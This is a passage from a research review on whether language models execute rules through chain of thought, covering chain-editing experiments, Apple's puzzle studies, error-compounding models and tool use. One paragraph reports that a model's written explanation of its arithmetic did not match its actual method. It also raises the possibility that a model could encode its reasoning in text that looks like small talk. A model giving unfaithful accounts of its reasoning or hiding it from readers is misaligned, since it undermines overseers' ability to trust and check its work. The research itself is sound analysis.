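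On many datasets, models that wrote a plan and then answered immediately got only a small part of the gain from chain of thought. To get most of the gain, they had to carry out the plan in writing, so the written steps mainly helped with execution. An outside program did even better in most settings. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" of such a program.

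This fits both the view that models carry out rules in writing and Marcus's view that they do it worse than conventional software. Both conclusions apply to models from 2024 and earlier that wrote a chain because a prompt asked for one. Reasoning models, which practice on long chains during training, may be much better at execution. The comparison also doesn't show how the chain helps, since writing more text could help a model regardless of the text's content.

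### Necessary work and truthful description

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real reasoning" often merge two questions. One is whether the model needs the chain, so that it would fail if the chain were removed or its content changed. The other is whether the chain truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. For example, one student may need to scribble numbers that only she can interpret to solve a problem, while another may do a sum in his head and then write out the method the teacher wants to see.

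Researchers can test whether the written steps help a model reach its answer by changing the steps or the training data and measuring accuracy. Testing whether the steps truthfully describe the model's computation is harder, because researchers also have to know what happened in the activations.

### Editing the chain halfway

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, stopped nine open reasoning models partway through a chain, changed the text, and let each model continue from there. They used 600 competition math problems that all the models had solved, plus several hundred problems in science and logic. Their seven changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a rewording of everything so far. With eight continuations for each altered chain, they collected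 about 2.9 million.

One problem is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original (the answer is 64). When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and set up the correct equation. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the Constitution, the model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the problem and returned to the two-digit number.

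In most conditions, the models still recovered and reached the right answer in a majority of the eight continuations for nearly every problem. The smallest model did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with time to reason between the steps. These results look better than those of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, whose small models lost at least half their accuracy. But von Recum and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and only on problems the models could already solve.

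The chain still affected what the models generated. They processed the inserted text, generated objections to it and added more text to compensate. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the chain more than three times as long on average, though two models account for much of that increase. The experiment shows that the answer didn't depend on any single line. Testing whether it depended on the chain as a whole would require removing the chain.

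Rewording reduced accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the content. About 15% of sentences in ordinary chains express doubt, such as "let me check". When another model reworded the chains, it removed many of these expressions, and the reasoning model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of its sentences. Von Recum and colleagues think this drop in doubt explains the drop in accuracy. In another test, on logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start of the chain, and the share of problems that the models mostly got right rose by 20.5 percentage points.

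In these chains, the word "wait" triggers a check, although it has no role in long multiplication itself. The text therefore helps control what the model does next, in addition to storing any results. Much also depends on which model reads the text. A model with 1.5 billion weights recovered in 65% of cases when it continued its own chains and in only 67% when it continued those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued the small model's chains.

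### Training on the wrong traces

Kambhampati's group went further and trained models on steps that had nothing to do with the problem. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. Before the path, each model wrote the steps of A*, a classic search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always picks the one with the smallest value of

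$$f = g + h, \qquad h = |x - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

where $g$ is the number of moves needed to reach the cell and $h$ estimates how many remain. Since these rules are exact, a program can check every written step, which nobody can do for the rambling chains of a commercial model.

One model was trained on half a million mazes, each with its solution and the correct search steps. A second was trained on the same mazes and solutions, but with search steps taken from other mazes chosen at random. On new mazes of the same kind, the first model found a valid path in 79.9% of cases and the second in 83.3%, while a model trained on solutions alone did so in 10%. On a different kind of maze, which could contain loops, the first model found a valid path in 56.2% of cases and the second in 89.1%.

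Even the models trained on correct steps didn't always follow them. For mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths came after a valid search. For mazes with loops, the share was 81.1%. After reinforcement learning, it fell to 43.4%, although accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the steps doesn't come from their meaning. When they swapped the steps in only some of the training examples, a small share of swapped steps lowered accuracy, and larger shares raised it again. They suspect that consistency matters more than correctness.

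The result is evidence against the idea that a chain always works by carrying out an algorithm, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. Search steps from a random maze contain no information about the maze being solved, so they can't carry its intermediate results back to the first layer. They may help in the same way as filler tokens, or by making training easier. The path is also a written chain, since each move becomes input for the next, and solving these mazes apparently takes few serial steps beyond writing the path. Irrelevant text shouldn't help with a long enough list of shuffles, because the current order has to be stored somewhere.

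These were small models trained on a single task. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results for Qwen3 8B, a general language model they trained further on the mazes.

### The mirage experiments

In their "mirage" study, Zhao and colleagues used short strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem consists of two operations in a row, and the chain of thought is the string produced by the first operation.

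On combinations from training, the models got the whole chain and the answer right every time. In another test, they were trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. They got 0.01% right, though they had practiced this operation in the other combinations. Their intermediate string was always correct, so the errors were in the final one.

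The opposite mismatch appeared when a model that had learned only "alphabet, then position" had to do "position, then alphabet". It always gave the right answer but never wrote the right intermediate string, because it was repeating the order it knew. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model can write NCCYR where PPLEA belongs and still finish correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also support their view of chains as reproduced patterns with a theorem. If $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no single error can cost more than $B$, then with high probability

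$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

But the theorem only sets an upper limit on the error. When the two sets of problems have nothing in common, $\Delta$ is 1, and the formula allows an error of $2B$, which is more than the maximum possible error. A model that had learned the rule would make no errors and still satisfy the formula, so the theorem allows for failure on new problems but does not predict it.

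The experiments are better evidence, but they support only a narrow claim. With two operations and three combinations, training does little to teach a network that the operations are separate parts it can recombine. Feng and colleagues trained networks on varied expressions, and those networks did generalize to longer ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a small share of examples of the new combination, about 1.5 in 10,000, quickly fixed the failure. They see this as patching one more gap, but it could equally mean that the model already had most of what it needed. They observed similar trends when they trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter problems. However, they can't tell how far an everyday question is from a commercial model's training data, because developers keep that data private.

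### When a written proof makes the verdict worse

In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan of Harvard trained existing language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true or false. They trained some models to write a proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. The dataset contains more than 23 million statements, each with a proof in Lean. The models were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

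The study sorted collections of statements by breadth, the variety of statements of a given size, and depth, the number of proof steps. Writing a proof generally helped on broad, shallow collections, especially in larger models, but hurt on narrow, deep ones. The widest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a model with 7 billion weights on variants of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two.

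This seems to be the reverse of what the theorems suggest, which is that written steps should help most on the deepest problems. But a long proof doesn't mean the verdict needs many steps. One of the narrow collections has statements such as "p implies (q or r or p)", which are true if the first proposition also appears in the list. A model can check this with a single lookup, while a formal proof has to work through the list. A shortcut for telling true from false may also keep working on larger examples in a narrow collection, so a direct answer can be right without anything like a derivation.

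On deep problems, the models that wrote out proofs also often kept writing and never reached a verdict. Apart from these unfinished answers, they tended to make fewer wrong classifications than the models that answered directly.

Tong and colleagues also analyzed a one-layer network on a simpler task, deciding whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. Doubling the chain's length requires a network twice as wide if it answers directly, but four times as wide if it first writes out all the symbols, because the relevant symbol is harder to pick out among so many. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives this dilution as the likely general explanation. The study is more cautious and treats failure to finish as an important cause in the large models.

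All the models in the study learned from fixed proofs. A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning can develop its own way of writing, and it gets no reward for a chain that never ends, so the harm may not extend to such models.

### Right answers after wrong steps

The studies of mazes, letter strings and logic all found correct answers after invalid steps. This shows that a reader can't treat the chain as the reason for the answer, but it doesn't directly test whether the chain truthfully describes the model's calculation. An invalid step may accurately record a faulty calculation, and a model may write a valid proof to fit a verdict it has already reached. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, which is a valid method but not the one it used.

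Whether a model needs its written steps probably depends on how hard the problem is for that model. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers corrupted or removed steps and the answers often stayed the same. This is expected when a model can solve the problem without writing out steps, and models can solve a growing range of problems this way. On these problems, the written steps need not match the computation that produces the answer.

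On harder problems the model has to pass intermediate results through the text in some form. This limits how misleading a chain of thought can be, but it doesn't guarantee that people can read it. For example, a model that tracks five objects through more shuffles than its layers can handle must write down their order as it goes, but it could do so in a code that looks like small talk.

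## Whether rule-following survives rewording and length

A rule should work regardless of a problem's wording or length, so researchers vary both. In the experiments below, the models had no tools, but most could write out their steps.

### Easy questions in four versions

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models could still solve grade-school word problems after the problems were altered. Critics often cite the study as evidence of pattern matching, but its models are at least two years old. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on familiar puzzles that tend to mislead them. Three models solved 54 to 60% of its 149 puzzles when they wrote out their reasoning first, and 30 to 48% when they didn't.

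Current models are less easily led into mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the layout. The variants need the same skill, though the answer may change. Every model answered every question six times.

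The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a much stricter score. If a model answers question $j$ of a family correctly $c_j$ times out of six, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A family's score is the chance that sixteen answers, four chosen at random for each of its four questions, are all correct. One wrong answer among the family's 24 cuts the score from 1 to one third. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

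The strict score would be much lower if errors were spread evenly. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, gets sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

Wording seems to explain little of this. Variants were about as hard as originals, and when one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant and made few errors on the other three questions. Memorization can't explain that, since Kelly and colleagues wrote the originals themselves. Some variants are probably harder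 to see or to work out.

Most of the remaining gap comes from misreading images, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Images accompany 58% of the questions. The nine best models had strict scores of 83 to 97% on families without images and 64 to 89% on families with them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% in the category closest to carrying out rules, which includes arithmetic, sorting and editing strings of letters. These tasks also depend heavily on written steps. When Gemini 4 Carbon had to think less, its score in this category fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score hardly changed.

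The pattern-matching view predicts that models will answer the well-known version of a question and overlook the changed detail. Kelly and colleagues found this error, or the acceptance of a false premise, in 8% of the wrong answers, which is less than 1% of all answers. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors by cause.

These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed. People working with pen and paper answered 91% of the originals correctly. The questions typically take a person about a minute, so even a model that passes all of them might not be able to follow a rule for a thousand steps.

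### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute about length began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. Four of its six authors had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*. The team chose four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colors. They change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other color, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

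Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 and reasoning model R1 on puzzles. A simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds' accuracy fell to zero.

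Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the complete solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in exact computation and in following logical steps.

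Shojaee and colleagues noticed irregularities that a reliable procedure would not produce. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the model had rarely seen one in training.

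### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply mostly written by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. Solving the puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, listing them takes some 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. This suggests that they had learned the rule, but not that they could follow it for 32,767 moves.

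Lawsen also pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three, so the models had received zeros on impossible puzzles.

The objection about the boat was clearly right. Output limits explain less, because 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before reaching nine disks. He suggests that the models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write.

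In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped river crossings with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They added that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. This is hard to reconcile with Lawsen's explanation, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

They also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the collapse. R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they made it always choose the most probable token. With random sampling, it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. Sampling is therefore not the main cause, but the test doesn't rule out small inaccuracies in the activations, which would produce the same mistake on every run.

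Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around the output limit, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled with only four. The two copies rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

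The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably brought 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 moves. This version is easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so every actor stays with their own agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. The model could repeat a simple routine for a long time but had more trouble when it had to search for a sequence that worked.

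### How small errors add up

Occasional slips add up even if a model knows the rule. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes $H$ steps with probability $p^H$. Setting this to one half gives the length it completes half the time:

$$p^H = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, $H$, the problem length at which a model succeeds half the time, is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. It is hard to distinguish these two models with a short test, even though one can handle problems ten times as long as the other. To succeed 95% of the time, they would be limited to much shorter problems of about 5 and 51 steps.

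The decline looks sudden in the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution at three constant levels of accuracy.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 36% | 90% |
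| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

If a model gets one Tower of Hanoi move in a thousand wrong, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 88% with seven disks to 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made this point in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* using 13 disks, where 99.99% accuracy per move gives a 44% chance of success. They criticized Apple for not comparing its results with the success rate expected from a constant error rate.

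Sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a rule is missing, though some researchers still draw that conclusion from it. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often dropped by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They assume that a real algorithm would degrade gradually, so they take the abrupt drops as a sign of brittle heuristics. But they also give the formula $p^{2^n-1}$ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it produces a sharp collapse.

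Small errors compounding over many moves don't explain the models' failures in every puzzle. Apple reported collapse in Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes only 24 moves. For accuracy to fall to 5% over 24 moves, a model has to get about 12% of its moves wrong. For the 11-move river crossing, it would have to get about 24% wrong. These rates are too high to be occasional slips. In Checker Jumping, the models failed at the same puzzle size even when given the algorithm, and I think this is Apple's strongest evidence.

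### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived it and then tested how real models depart from these assumptions. To measure execution alone, they removed everything a model might have to plan or remember. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the total after both is 22.

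Without written thinking, all but the two smallest models got the first turn right every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. This fits how the models were trained, which was to predict text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. If they were following a rule, earlier errors should not matter, because adding the next number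 is no harder after a wrong total than after a right one.

When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought on each turn, earlier errors no longer reduced their accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models less to continue the text and more to solve the task. The models also didn't refer to earlier turns in their thinking.

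In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at two words, while R1 managed about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made at most about one uncorrected error in 4,500 steps. A sum is an easy case, though, because the numbers can be added in any order.

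Reasoning models correct some of their own errors, so the assumption that models never do is also wrong for them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, though not on a logic test called LogiQA2. If a model repairs a share $s$ of its errors, the length it can complete grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-s)$. Repairing nine out of ten errors would therefore extend that length about as much as making a tenth as many errors.

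### A correct method with imprecise attention

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explicit alternative to Apple's "collapse of reasoning". They propose that the network uses a correct method but its attention is slightly off. When a text contains many similar tokens, such as digits, a little attention leaks to the wrong ones, and the resulting error grows as the text gets longer. Once the error crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

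They assume that the error can point in $q$ directions, one for each plausible wrong answer, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task. This leads to a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, $q$ and a noise rate $r$. For $q = 2$ it simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

According to this formula, a model that is right half the time at some length is right 94% of the time at half that length and 16% of the time at twice that length. With a constant error rate, those figures would be 71% and 25%. The formula's curve therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

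Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on answers to about 200,000 prompts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The prompts covered eight tasks, such as reversing lists and applying a series of simple calculations. The formula fitted the results well on most tasks, while a constant error rate did not. It failed completely in one case, and there were signs that models switch between methods in arithmetic. A good fit can't prove that the attention explanation is right, but it weakens the argument that a steep decline in accuracy means the model lacks the rule. A model using a correct method with imprecise attention could show the same decline.

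### Following a procedure to the end

Two studies from 2026 tested longer procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps, such as "S5 = S4 / S2". Each step is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of values the model already has. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. The accuracy of Kimi K2.5, the largest model and one of the newest, fell by more than 55 percentage points.

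Some of these failures have little to do with following the procedure. With 95 steps, 43% of the incorrect results had no answer in the required format. Repeated multiplication also produced some numbers above $10^{190}$. When all values stayed below 100, accuracy fell less, from 60% to 34%.

Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps of the ten models that usually showed them. On average, these models got through 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step procedure, or about 27 steps. A constant error rate of 4% per step would produce similar figures, 89% and 25%. The averages combine very different models, so they don't prove that the rate is constant, but they give no sign that the models stop following the procedure when it gets long.

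Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at all lengths, but state-tracking errors, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 23% to 36% of first errors as the procedures got longer. Some of the arithmetic errors were small approximations. When Panda and colleagues accepted deviations of up to 1%, one model's share of correct steps before the first error rose from 52% to 85%.

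Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for a stricter limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main test, a model has to rearrange 8, 12 or 16 objects into a given order by swapping neighbors. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31, depending on the model. Repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order solves the puzzle, so a model that followed this simple rule would only have to keep track of the objects' current order.

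Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises with every step. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $\gamma$ measures how fast attention deteriorates and $L$ is the number of steps over which it stays usable, then

$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + \gamma\frac{d}{L}, \qquad P(\text{no error in } m \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-m\varepsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

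For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free solution then falls to one half after about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%. The chance falls below 95% between the second and third steps.

The formula describes the results well, but Guo and colleagues chose its numbers to fit those same results. It also treats every error as final, although the tests count a puzzle as solved if the last position is right. The attention-based explanation is tentative. They measured how attention spreads over more of the text as a chain grows, but this spread accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure.

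They conclude that the limit lies in the architecture, partly because further training on 5,000 optimal solutions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. But that experiment used only one model, with 8 billion weights. Tzamos's hand-built transformer runs programs reliably for millions of steps, which rules out a general limit of about 30. GPT-5 has also summed more than 1,000 numbers, which makes such a limit unlikely, though a running total is easier to track than the order of sixteen objects.

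The twelve models in the study range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The reasoning models ran only at medium effort, so Guo and colleagues call those models' limits lower bounds. The range of 19 to 31 steps applies to these models under these conditions and is weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

### A missing rule or a noisy one

A model that fails on long puzzles may or may not lack the rule, depending on how it fails. If it applies the rule but occasionally slips, its first error should come after roughly the same number of steps whatever the size of the puzzle, whereas a model that imitates familiar solutions may make its first error within the first few moves of an unfamiliar puzzle.

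Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record looks more like imitation. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten, and the number of correct moves it made before failing varied widely from puzzle to puzzle. Some of that variation comes from the puzzles, since River Crossing with a small boat requires a search and the Tower of Hanoi doesn't. But the reasoning models also failed at Checker Jumping when they were given an algorithm that they could follow without searching.

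The later results look more like noise. Panda and colleagues' models made errors at a fairly steady rate, and GPT-5 added up a thousand numbers it had never seen in that combination. In *Humanity's First Exam*, some answers contained a correct derivation but gave a final result that didn't match it. Nearly all failures on simple text procedures came from the smallest models.

Someone who multiplies two fifty-digit numbers by hand will probably make a mistake somewhere, so a definition of rule-following strict enough to exclude noisy procedures would exclude that person too. But unlike someone who is guessing, they can find the mistake and fix it. Reasoning models increasingly do this, while Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off made more errors after seeing its own earlier errors.

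The newest models could change this assessment. Bubeck says that models from GPT-5.5 on no longer fail Apple's puzzles, but we can't check this against these studies because none of them ran GPT-5.5 or a later model on long puzzles. If slips are the main problem, each drop in the error rate should let models solve longer puzzles of every kind, including unfamiliar ones. If examples are the main problem, progress should be uneven and depend on what developers trained the models on.

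## What changes when tools are added or removed

If models fail on long problems because of slips, using a program that doesn't make them should help a lot. The simplest test is to give one model the same questions with and without a tool. In 2025, xAI reported that its model Grok 4 correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, without tools and 38.6% with them. But Grok's tools include web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts. Measuring how much exact calculation helps requires questions that contain all the information a model needs.

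### Puzzles with and without a solver

In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 329 puzzles. In each, the model must find an object that meets a list of conditions or report that none exists, and a program checks the answer. One of the 39 puzzle types requires a Golomb ruler, on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. Marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 work, because the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

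The models first worked without tools. In a second run, they could execute Python code in up to eight rounds. The Python installation included SAT solvers, which search for values that satisfy all of a given set of logical conditions or prove that there are none.

| Model | Without tools | With Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
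| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% |

With tools, the six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI gained 28 percentage points on average. The average gain across all twelve models was about 20 points, though gpt-oss-120b lost three. The gains would probably be smaller on unselected puzzles, because Pati and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least one frontier model had failed. On an easier set, tools raised GPT-5.5's score only from 87.6% to 91.7%.

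Without tools, the models were much better at telling whether a puzzle had a solution than at producing one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged correctly whether a solution existed for 72% of the puzzles, but most of the solutions it submitted broke a condition. It got fewer answers fully right than if it had answered "impossible" every time, which scores 30.7%. With tools, it judged correctly whether a solution existed for 91.8% of the puzzles and got the whole answer right for 70.5%.

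Pati and colleagues attribute Sonnet's large gain from tools to its running without a budget for extended thinking. Finding a valid object takes a lot of trial and error. A model can do this in a long chain of thought or have a program do it, and a model that can do neither has to guess. They therefore call tools and thinking "partially fungible", meaning that one can partly replace the other. Sonnet with tools did score higher than GPT-5.5 without them, but these are different models. A more direct test would give one model several thinking budgets, each with and without tools. GPT-5.5, the best model without tools, still gained 14 points when it had them, so the replacement is only partial.

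Most successful runs took several rounds, in which the model wrote a program, read the error or result, and corrected the program. Pati and colleagues replayed the recorded runs and cut them off after four rounds instead of eight, which lowered one model's score by as much as 37 points. The models didn't know about the four-round limit, and their scores might have dropped less if they had been able to plan for it.

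### A correct program that nobody runs

Giving a model an interpreter changes several things at once. The model writes its method down as a program, which may help it organize the problem. It gets more attempts, with feedback after each. And a computer carries out the steps. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tried to find out which of these changes matters. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution" and refers to problems unlike those in training.)

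Their puzzle is about an unknown set of rules that turn a row of 0s and 1s into a label. The label starts at 0. Each rule has its own switch and uses three of twelve data bits, and it flips the label if the switch is on and all three bits are 1. The model receives the first $g$ rules and 32 labeled rows, and has to work out which three bits the next rule uses. If $a_j$ is 1 when the switch of rule $j$ is on, and $M_j$ is 1 when its three bits are all 1, the label of a row is

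$$y = a_1M_1 \oplus a_2M_2 \oplus \dots \oplus a_gM_g \oplus M_{g+1}$$

where ⊕ means "flip if the next term is 1". The last term has no $a$ because its switch is on in every row.

Solving this is routine. The model undoes the flips made by the known rules, which leaves only the effect of the new one. In every row where a 1 remains, the three unknown bits must all be 1, so the model looks for the bits that are 1 in all of these rows. The method stays the same as the number of known rules grows, but it takes more work. About half the switches are on in each row, so 255 known rules require about 4,000 checks. If a model got one check in a thousand wrong, it would have less than a 2% chance of getting them all right.

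With 15 known rules and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 rules, each solved 3 out of 100. With 255, even at high reasoning effort, Sol solved one out of 100 and Opus none. When the models could run code, the number of rules hardly mattered. Opus solved 49 out of 50 puzzles with 127 rules and 49 out of 50 with 255. Sol solved all 50 with 127 rules and 44 of the 46 it completed with 255. Server errors ended its other four attempts.

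For the control experiment, Koplow and colleagues used two small reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. After a model had solved a puzzle with 31 known rules by running a program, they left the program and its output in view, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it new rows for the next rule. It could revise its answer three times. In 500 trials, the smaller model got 0.2% right at first and 0% after its revisions, while the larger one stayed at 0.4%. Random guessing would get 1 in 220 right, or 0.45%.

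So a correct program and several attempts didn't help the two Qwen models unless a computer ran the program. This is strong evidence about those models, but Koplow and colleagues didn't repeat the control with Sol or Opus. A model that can solve puzzles with 15 known rules on its own might be able to work through a program for 32. Feedback did help the smaller model. With 127 known rules, it needed several rounds of running and correcting its program, while the larger model often needed to run only one program.

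### Following one's own code by hand

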